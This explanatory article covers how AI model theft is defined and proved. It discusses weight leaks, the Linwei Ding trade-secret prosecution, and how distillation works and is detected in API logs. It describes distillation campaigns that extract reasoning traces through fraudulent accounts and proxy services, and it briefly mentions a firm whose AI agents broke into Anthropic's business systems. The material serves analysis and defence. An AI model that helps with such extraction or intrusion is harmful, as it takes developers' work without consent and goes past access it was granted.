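# How AI model theft is investigated and proved, and how it differs from security concerns about open models

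## What counts as stealing an AI model?

AI model theft means taking a trained AI model, or its abilities, without the consent of the company that built it. People apply the term both to a hacker who copies a secret file and to a competitor that pays for access to a chatbot, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The second practice is a form of distillation, and whether it counts as theft is disputed. On April 22, 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation by foreign rivals, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators the same day that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate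 Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

However theft is defined, an accusation of it concerns something a particular party has already done, whereas warnings that open models are dangerous concern what anyone might do with a file its developer chose to release.

### Weights, APIs and licences

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The glossary of Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts them using example data. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run, alter and build on the model without its maker's help. Toner says the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out hard but possible.

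Many leading developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a prompt and receives the model's answer, but not the weights. Companies count suspected distillation in exchanges, each made up of one prompt and its answer.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, usually under a licence that sets out what downloaders may do with them. Some licences permit almost anything, while others restrict commercial use or require credit to the developer. "Open source" is a stricter label. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for models whose code, training data and documentation are also public, on terms that let people use them for any purpose, though they note disagreement about which parts a developer must release. Under the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to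 Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), users of an open-weight model can read every probability it calculates. Distillation originally relied on those probabilities.

### Two forms of distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the method at Google to compress a large model into a small one that takes less compute to run. They observed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects something the classifier has learned about how things look.

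Such small probabilities barely affect training, so the method first flattens them. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ (a logit) for each possible answer $i$, and converts the scores into probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

If the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at the normal temperature of 1 are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so a student can learn from all three.

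A language model does the same thing with text. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, then measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give a general formula for it, which in simpler notation reads

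$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{t} D\left(q_t^{\tau} \,\|\, p_t^{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $x$ for a piece of text and $N$ for the number of texts in the training set. The loss is summed over token positions $t$ within each text, then averaged over texts. The teacher's probabilities for the next token, given everything before position $t$, are $q_t^{\tau}$, and the student's, which depend on $\theta$, are $p_t^{\tau}$, both at temperature $\tau$. $D$ measures the gap between them and is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Where the correct answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term that trains the student to predict them. They give this term a lower weight and multiply the first by $\tau^2$, because softening the probabilities shrinks the first term's influence by that factor.

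In one test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made only 74 errors. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, and after they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Most API customers cannot do any of this, because they do not get the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose their logits. The customer has only the text that the teacher wrote, so the formula assigns probability 1 to the teacher's token $x_t$ at each position. At the normal temperature, the gap there becomes $-\log p_t(x_t)$, which is small when the student gives that token a high probability. Training the student to reduce this gap is ordinary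 fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on example answers), except that another model wrote the examples. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, treats this as the standard method when only text is available. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for it, since the original technique does not work through an API.

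The most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Providers usually hide or summarise it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes prompts that people use to extract it. In experiments for *The Distillation Game* (2026), models trained on summarised traces still learned something from them, though less than from full ones.

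Laboratories routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner points out, and OpenAI offers tools that let customers distil its models into custom versions. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer practice, in which a laboratory trains several specialist copies of one model, for mathematics or coding for instance, and then distils them into a single student. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its V4 model this way, and Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A technical report that mentions distillation is therefore not admitting theft, because whether distillation counts as stealing depends on who owned the teacher and what the owner allowed.

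### Four acts that people call theft

The clearest case is copying a weights file. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies the file from the developer's machines gets the entire model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner estimates it took to create. The developer keeps its own copy and can still sell access, but it has lost exclusive control. Because nothing goes missing, it may not notice the theft for some time.

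A leak by someone who received the file in confidence has much the same result, but it begins with authorized access. The developer gives the weights to a cloud host, a customer or an outside researcher, who promises to keep them private and then passes them on. Because the recipient was allowed to have the file, the wrong is the disclosure, and a record of the original transfer doesn't prove wrongdoing. If the file reaches the public internet, the developer keeps its own copy and any claim against the leaker, but it can't recover the copies others have downloaded.

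Illicit distillation is training a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. The developer doing this takes no files from the competitor. It collects text, often text it has paid for, and the competitor keeps its weights secret. The competitor may still lose part of its lead, because the other developer can speed up or skip some stages of its own work. The new model, called the student, has different weights, perhaps a different design, and only some of the abilities of the original model, called the teacher. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a student can pick up its teacher's style while being less accurate on facts.

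Definitions of adversarial distillation differ on who can commit it. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts it with distillation that happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, so its definition depends mainly on consent. CNAS limits the term to unauthorised extraction from US systems for the benefit of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, which excludes an American start-up that did the same thing. Consent is the more useful test for questions of proof, because the nationality of the student model's owner makes no difference to them.

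A company can also misuse open weights by breaking their licence. It lawfully downloads a published model but then breaches a condition, for example by selling the model under its own name when the licence requires credit. The company hasn't taken a secret, because the weights were already public. The owner loses only what the licence required in return for the download, which could be credit, a fee or a limit on use.

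Stealing other things from a laboratory, such as training methods, datasets or chip designs, can greatly help a rival, but it is a different accusation from stealing a model.

### What a distillation accusation has to prove

If a weights file turns up on a rival's server, most of the argument is over. Distillation leaves no such object behind, and a complete accusation needs five links:

1. The accused, or someone acting for it, gained access to the teacher model.
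2. It collected the model's outputs.
3. It trained a model on them.
4. That model became more capable as a result.
5. Something in this sequence broke a rule, whether a contract, a licence or a law.

Accusers can most easily prove access and collection, because both leave traces on the accusers' own servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories, described largely this kind of evidence, such as account details, network addresses and the volume and pattern of prompts. But a log of answers sent does not by itself prove that anyone kept them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a strong interest in catching distillers, also concedes that each collection method it describes has benign uses. For example, a company that tests a competitor's product, or uses one model to grade another's work, may also send thousands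 of similar prompts.

The accuser normally cannot inspect the machines on which the accused trains its models. It is also not always clear what counts as training on a rival model's outputs. CNAS lists four ways to use a rival's model (the teacher) to train a new one (the student): writing training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning up existing data and grading the student's attempts. In the last two, the student may never be trained on a sentence that the teacher wrote. Lambert would count nearly all of these uses as distillation, but a test that looks for the teacher's phrasing in the student's output could easily miss the last two.

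The fourth link is the hardest to prove because it is a claim about cause. The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without. *The Distillation Game* did this on a small scale with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. On a test of school arithmetic problems, the original model scored 0.76%. Training on questions and answers alone raised the score to 3.43%, while training on reasoning traces from three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. That is about as clear as evidence of cause gets. On a harder mathematics test, however, the original model scored 1.01%, training on questions and answers raised the score to 11.25%, and training on the traces raised it to between 12% and 16%. Most of that improvement came without the teachers' reasoning, but someone who saw only the first and last scores would credit the teachers with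 all of it.

Outsiders cannot run that comparison on a large laboratory's flagship model. According to CNAS, analysts lack the baseline model, the developer's own data and the distilled data, and even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still considers the existing evidence strong enough to act on, partly because well-funded firms would probably not keep distilling models if they did not benefit from it.

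That inference is reasonable for the practice in general but weak for any particular model. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports experiments in which training on another model's text made the student model worse. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, followed by a lot of filtering and further training. A sudden improvement doesn't prove that a model was trained on another's output either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives three ways for a laboratory with less computing power to catch up: improve its own algorithms and data faster, replicate the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of their models.

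Whether a developer broke the rules is partly separate from whether it trained on a model's outputs or gained from doing so. The terms of most commercial APIs forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so training may itself be the breach. But a customer who opens accounts under false names has usually broken the terms even if no training follows, and a developer can distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it, gain a lot, and do nothing wrong. The US government accepts this distinction in principle. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory that accuses six Chinese companies, calls distillation a legitimate technique and alleges violations of terms of use. Klaassen's *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) objects that the US government defends American companies'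 training on other people's writing as fair use. Whether a breach of terms is also unlawful is a separate legal question.

In this invented case, evidence for the first two links could easily be mistaken for evidence of all five. Alder sells a coding model through an API. It finds 60 accounts that share one payment card, which belongs to an employee of its rival, Birch. In three weeks the accounts have sent 90,000 prompts, nearly all requests for worked solutions to programming problems, and a script on Birch's network has saved every reply. Two months later Birch releases a model that is much better at coding than its last one. Alder announces that Birch has stolen its model.

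Alder has good evidence of access and collection, and probably of a breach of its account terms. But Birch may have used the answers only to compare each new version of its model with Alder's. Or it may have trained a trial model on them, discarded it because it got worse, and improved its released model by training on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Alder's logs would look the same in either case as they would if Birch had trained its released model on every answer. To find out which happened, Alder would need Birch's training records, a witness from inside the company, or some trace of its own model in the one Birch released.

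## When have model weights actually leaked or been stolen?

In the three best-known cases, the copying of weights was easy to prove because someone posted the files online and the owner acknowledged that they were its own.

### Three leaks, 2022 to 2024

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. On October 6, 2022, days after it launched an anime image generator, an intruder broke into its account on GitHub (a site where programmers store code) and other company repositories. The generator's weights and source code were soon circulating as a torrent, a download that users' computers share directly with one another. NovelAI publicly confirmed the breach and said it was investigating. It had built the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime pictures, so the secret it lost was mainly that extra training. NovelAI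 kept selling the service, but hobbyists could now run the same model at home for free.

Meta's LLaMA weights leaked through people to whom the company had given access. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a torrent of the files appeared on the forum 4chan. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub to save Meta bandwidth. Meta did not deny that the files were real. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process and that it would keep giving researchers access. It also sent copyright takedown notices, and GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading the weights. The tool's author, Shawn Presser, said he would contest the notice, arguing that nobody can hold copyright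 in weights. The notices made the files a little harder to find, but people who already had them kept their copies.

The third leak was of a model made by the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without saying where it came from. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like a model that Mistral sold only through its API. Some suspected a leak, and others suspected distillation, meaning that somebody had trained an open model on Mistral's answers. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to save memory, and it carried a hidden identifying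 mark. Mistral let the download stay up, and Mensch commented on its page to suggest that the uploader consider crediting the company.

An admission like Mensch's is good evidence, since a company gains little by announcing that it has lost control of its model. Without it, the similarity between the answers would not have shown which of the two explanations was correct.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

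When the accused fights the charge, the accuser has to reconstruct the copying. The US government did this in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Ding took information about the machines that train models but, as far as the charges show, did not take a model.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps chips run machine learning efficiently, a job that gave him access to confidential documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He copied material from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The department alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that this got the material past the software Google uses to catch confidential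 data leaving its network.

Prosecutors also described Ding's activities outside Google. In June 2022, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In one document, the company mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

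On December 2, 2023, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and signed an affidavit saying he had permanently deleted all the non-public information he held. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On December 29, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads from 2022 and 2023.

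So Google had the evidence in its records for up to nineteen months before anyone looked for it. The company logged file transfers, login addresses and badge scans, and had a system that raised an alert when an employee's badge and login were used in different places. This monitoring did not stop the copying, though the records were detailed enough to reconstruct it later.

Badge scans also falsely placed Ding at his US office on days in December 2023 when he was in China. Security footage showed another employee scanning the badge for him. Badge logs, like other access logs, record the use of a credential, so the footage was needed to identify who had used it.

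In January 2024 the FBI got a search warrant for the two cloud accounts and found the 500-odd files in the first. This gave investigators proof of what Ding had kept, and they usually don't have such proof in a distillation case.

The first indictment, in March 2024, had four counts of trade-secret theft, each tied to a particular set of documents:

- specifications for version 4 of Google's TPU, the AI chip it designs for itself
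- specifications for version 6 of the TPU
- specifications for the systems built around the GPUs (AI chips bought from another company) in its data centres
- the design of the software that assigns work to all these chips.

A new indictment in February 2025 raised the total to fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* put the number of files at more than 1,000 and described seven categories of secrets, now including a custom network card.

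None of these descriptions mentions model weights. The department did not publicly itemise every file, and Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about models as well as chips, so the account could have contained other material. But he copied files by pasting their contents into a note-taking application, which works for documents but not for a file of several terabytes.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defence did not rest on denying the copying. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, which is why the indictment describes at length Google's guards, badges, restricted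 folders and employment agreements. A laboratory that lost its weights would also have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them.

After an eleven-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

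On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He had earlier told prosecutors that it was a "real stretch" to find that Ding intended to benefit a Chinese government body at the time of the uploads in spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. The prosecution had relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, but he applied in late 2023, after the uploads that the charges covered. By then, the judge said, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). There was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he meant to give it the secrets.

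Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported that the theft convictions stood. The theft counts cover taking, copying and possessing trade secrets, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner and knowing that this would injure the owner. Prosecutors therefore did not need to show that anyone had built anything with the files. An accuser has to prove much more to show that a rival's model improved through distillation.

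Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That report gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging the conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted in October, and the Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated.

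On October 19 the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan), and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Accounts of the case from before August may be unreliable. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, told a House committee in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict for this claim, but the announcement mentions no such encounter.

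### Two incidents in October 2026

On October 9, 2026, an OpenAI engineer was arrested, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. A recording device would pick up plans, and perhaps technical secrets, but it could not copy a weights file.

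The same month, Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours through another company's software. It said they had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that weights, source code and customers' conversations were not exposed. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outsiders invited to look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

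In both cases, the assurance about weights comes from the company with the most to lose from saying otherwise. Anthropic's assurance is more credible because Cathedral, which had every reason to advertise its best find, did not list weights among the things it reached. OpenAI's "no sign of access" is weaker than a denial, because it depends on how complete the logs were and how carefully someone read them.

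Mahmood also told the committee that insiders believe foreign governments regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but there is less evidence for this broader claim. Its source is a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, and the testimony names no stolen model, date or thief. People inside the laboratories may well know things that they cannot publish, but the three leaks, the Ding case and the October incidents include no confirmed theft by a foreign government or a rival laboratory.

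### What evidence would prove that someone copied weights

The owner's access logs can show which account opened the weights file, when, and from which machine. This narrows the search, but many people and programs have good reasons to open the file, since running or testing the model requires it. Investigators need a record of normal access to recognize unusual access. Someone other than the account's owner may also have used it, as happened with Ding's badge.

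Transfer volume is stronger evidence because weights are so large. At a steady gigabit per second, a fast office connection, moving three terabytes takes nearly seven hours. A transfer of that size to an unfamiliar address is hard to explain as ordinary work, whereas 2,000 pages of PDFs would not stand out among a day's email attachments. Size is still an imperfect signal, because laboratories send their own weights between data centres and rounding the weights shrinks the file. A model of 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits.

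Investigators can compare the hash of a suspect file with that of the original. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and with a modern method the chance that two different files do so by accident is negligible. A match proves that the suspect file is an exact copy, but not who copied it or whether they had permission. If the hashes differ, the file could still be an altered copy, because changing a single weight changes the hash completely. Quantising a model, as happened to miqu, changes almost all of its weights. To identify an altered copy, the model's owner has to compare the two sets of weights statistically.

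To find out who leaked a file, an owner can give each recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose a developer sends its model to three cloud hosts and changes a secret selection of weights in each copy, using a different pattern for each host and keeping the changes too small to affect the model's answers. If the second host's pattern appears in a file on a public forum, the leak came from the second host's copy. The pattern wouldn't show whether a careless employee, a disloyal one or an intruder was responsible. Mensch said that the miqu file carried a mark, but he did not say how the mark worked or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer.

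A strong case needs at least two of these kinds of evidence, because they establish different facts. A hash or a statistical comparison identifies the file, while logs and recipient marks help show how it got out. With only the logs, the owner may know that someone took something but not where it went.

### Why a lack of public cases proves little

The NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu leaks all became known because somebody published the files. A thief who wanted a model for private use would keep the files secret, and the owner might never notice the theft. An owner that did notice might keep quiet to protect an investigation or its reputation.

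Skilled thieves are also less likely to be caught. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a laboratory's weights and sorted attackers into five levels. The lowest level is amateurs with a few days and perhaps $1,000. The second is professional hackers working alone, the third is criminal groups and insiders, and the fourth is the ordinary operations of leading state agencies. The highest is the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to a thousand people, years of preparation and as much as $1 billion. The study concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years.

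The known cases come from the lower part of that scale. Two were leaks by people with authorised access or somebody close to them. Even Ding, who went undetected for more than a year at a company that logged his transfers, was not a skilled thief. Chhabria called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that kind of thief can go unnoticed for so long, a competent one might never be discovered.

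The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against a theft if the theft would probably stay secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that a state has secretly copied a certain model at 30%, and that one in five such thefts would become public within two years. After two years without news, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. For a leak onto the open internet, the estimate should fall close to zero over the same period, because almost everyone in the field would hear about such a leak within days.

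Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of false accounts and paid for answers from its models. A company that secretly held the weights of a leading American model would have less reason to do this, so the report is slight evidence that those laboratories don't already have them. It is weaker evidence against a theft by an intelligence service, which might not share what it took with a commercial laboratory.

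## How does a company trace distillation in its own records?

Anthropic's evidence for those false accounts comes from its own servers. When a customer sends a request through an API, the provider can usually record the prompt, the answer, the account, the time and the network address. Investigators search these records for prompts that seem designed to produce training data, and work out which accounts are acting together. Then they try to identify the organisation behind the accounts, which security researchers call attribution.

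### Finding suspicious prompts

A distiller's prompt can look ordinary. In February 2026, Anthropic published an approximate example, in which the distiller asks Claude (Anthropic's family of models) to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many businesses might send a similar prompt, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow ability.

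Repetition also makes the traffic easier to count. A laboratory that wants its training data in a uniform format tends to attach the same instruction to every question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, describes a campaign by the Chinese technology group Alibaba that added one fixed prompt to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before answering. Once investigators know a prompt's wording, they can search for every other request that contains it. This may be how Anthropic reached its exact figure of 770,609 exchanges for one ten-day operation by Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory that trades abroad as Z.ai.

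The subject matter of the prompts is a less consistent clue. Anthropic lists volume concentrated in a few areas as a mark of distillation. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), however, analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning. Both inferences may be right, since one developer may want a better coding model and another a model that reasons well in many languages. But if both narrow and broad questions can be suspicious, the range of subjects is weak evidence on its own.

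### Grouping the accounts

The number of requests each account sends can also be a poor guide to whether it is being used for distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or five or six a day per account. Many ordinary customers send more. Zhipu's 770,609 exchanges went through 273 accounts, or about 280 a day each, which is a lot for a person typing questions but not for a programmer whose coding software calls the model automatically.

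Investigators therefore look for accounts that act together. In DeepSeek's traffic, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It concluded that somebody was spreading a single job over many accounts to get more answers and avoid notice. Investigators may also group accounts that are linked only indirectly, such as when one shares a payment card with a second, which shares a network address with a third. This can group strangers together, because a whole university may use one network address.

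Proxy services make the grouping harder because they forward customers' requests through their own accounts, so the provider sees the service and not the customer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and many people there use such services. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the customers, some of whom pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A false name on an account is therefore good evidence that someone broke Anthropic's rules, but the person using it may be a student with no part in distillation.

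### Why one signal is not enough

Automated detectors sometimes flag legitimate accounts, and when fraudulent accounts are rare, these false flags can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a hypothetical company has 10 million accounts, including 20,000 fraudulent ones used by distillers. Its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts and has a false positive rate of 0.5%, meaning it wrongly flags one legitimate account in 200.

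The detector flags 19,800 of the fraudulent accounts and 49,900 of the 9,980,000 innocent ones, so only 28% of its flags are correct. If the company closed every flagged account, it would shut out about five innocent customers for every two distillers. Toner similarly warned senators that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity.

Now suppose that the company checks whether each flagged account shares a payment card with another flagged account. This is true of 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. The check leaves 17,820 fraudulent accounts and 499 innocent ones, and the share of correct flags rises to 97%. The same result follows from multiplying odds:

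$$\frac{20{,}000}{9{,}980{,}000}\times\frac{0.99}{0.005}\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}\approx 36$$

The fraction on the left gives the odds that an account is fraudulent before any test, about 1 to 499. For each test, the formula multiplies the odds by the chance that a fraudulent account triggers it divided by the chance that an innocent account does. This ratio is 198 for the detector and 90 for the payment check, which brings the odds to about 36 to 1 for an account that triggers both. Requiring both tests improves accuracy, but the company then misses 2,180 fraudulent accounts, compared with 200 using the detector alone.

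The multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent account that triggers one is no more likely than other innocent accounts to trigger the other. But a software company that tests its product with Claude might trigger both by sending thousands of nearly identical prompts from dozens of accounts and paying for them all with one card. If 40% of the wrongly flagged accounts belong to customers like that, the payment check leaves 19,960 innocent accounts flagged alongside the 17,820 fraudulent ones, so fewer than half of the flags are correct.

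A different kind of evidence helps more than another measure of the same behaviour. For example, a software company's nightly tests may resemble distillation in several ways, but they are unlikely to contain details that match the staff of a Chinese laboratory.

### Naming the laboratory

Anthropic said it had attributed its February cases with "high confidence", a phrase it did not define. It relied on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

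Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the time, the software that sent the request and details of the account. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The strength of this evidence depends on which details matched, and Anthropic has not published them. An unusual username that also appears on a researcher's professional page would be much stronger evidence than a matching city or job title.

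Even when a match is certain, it identifies a person, who may not be acting for an employer. Engineers at Chinese laboratories have the same reasons as other programmers to want Claude's help, and some may buy access privately from a reseller. A large number of requests doesn't always rule out private use. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, and fifty engineers each sending 100 requests a day would send about that many in a month.

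DeepSeek's prompts make private use less likely. According to Anthropic, Claude was asked to grade answers against a set of criteria, write out the reasoning behind completed answers, and produce censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. The political questions suggest a developer that serves users in China. Together with the grading and reasoning requests, they look much more like work on a model than help with everyday programming.

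The timing of a model release can add to the case. Anthropic compared the traffic it attributed to MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, with MiniMax's public product plans, and says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. On its own, a nearby release is weak evidence because laboratories release models so often. If each of seven laboratories had a one-in-four chance of releasing a model in any fortnight, at least one would do so in 87% of fortnights, so an investigator could usually find a release to fit the traffic. A release is stronger evidence if other evidence already points to one laboratory and the investigator predicted the release. Anthropic could have made such a prediction about MiniMax but has not said whether it did.

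Anthropic also released a new model during that campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A switch on that scale suggests that one organisation controlled the accounts. The switch does little to identify the organisation, since many ordinary customers also want the latest model on the day it appears.

Reports from other providers are useful if the providers reached their conclusions independently. If two companies notice the same proxy service, they confirm that it exists, but either could be wrong about which of its customers sent the prompts. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed every request from those accounts to Alibaba would have overcounted Alibaba's requests.

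One case in the September report offers a better way for providers to check each other. Anthropic says that Zhipu collected answers from another American company's leading model and used Claude to grade them. The other company should have a record of sending those answers, which the two companies could compare with the text Claude received. Anthropic did not name the company or say whether they had made this comparison.

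### Anthropic's three disclosures

Anthropic published its first findings on February 23, 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

Anthropic's second disclosure was a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the two parties on the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters obtained a copy. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet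 against Claude* added that the operators sought Claude's skill at software engineering and multi-step tasks.

The September threat report covered seven laboratories, including the four Anthropic had already named. It came out on September 10, around the time the US agencies issued their advisory on distillation and Beijing rejected it (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

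| Laboratory | February post | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not named | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not named | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | not named | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
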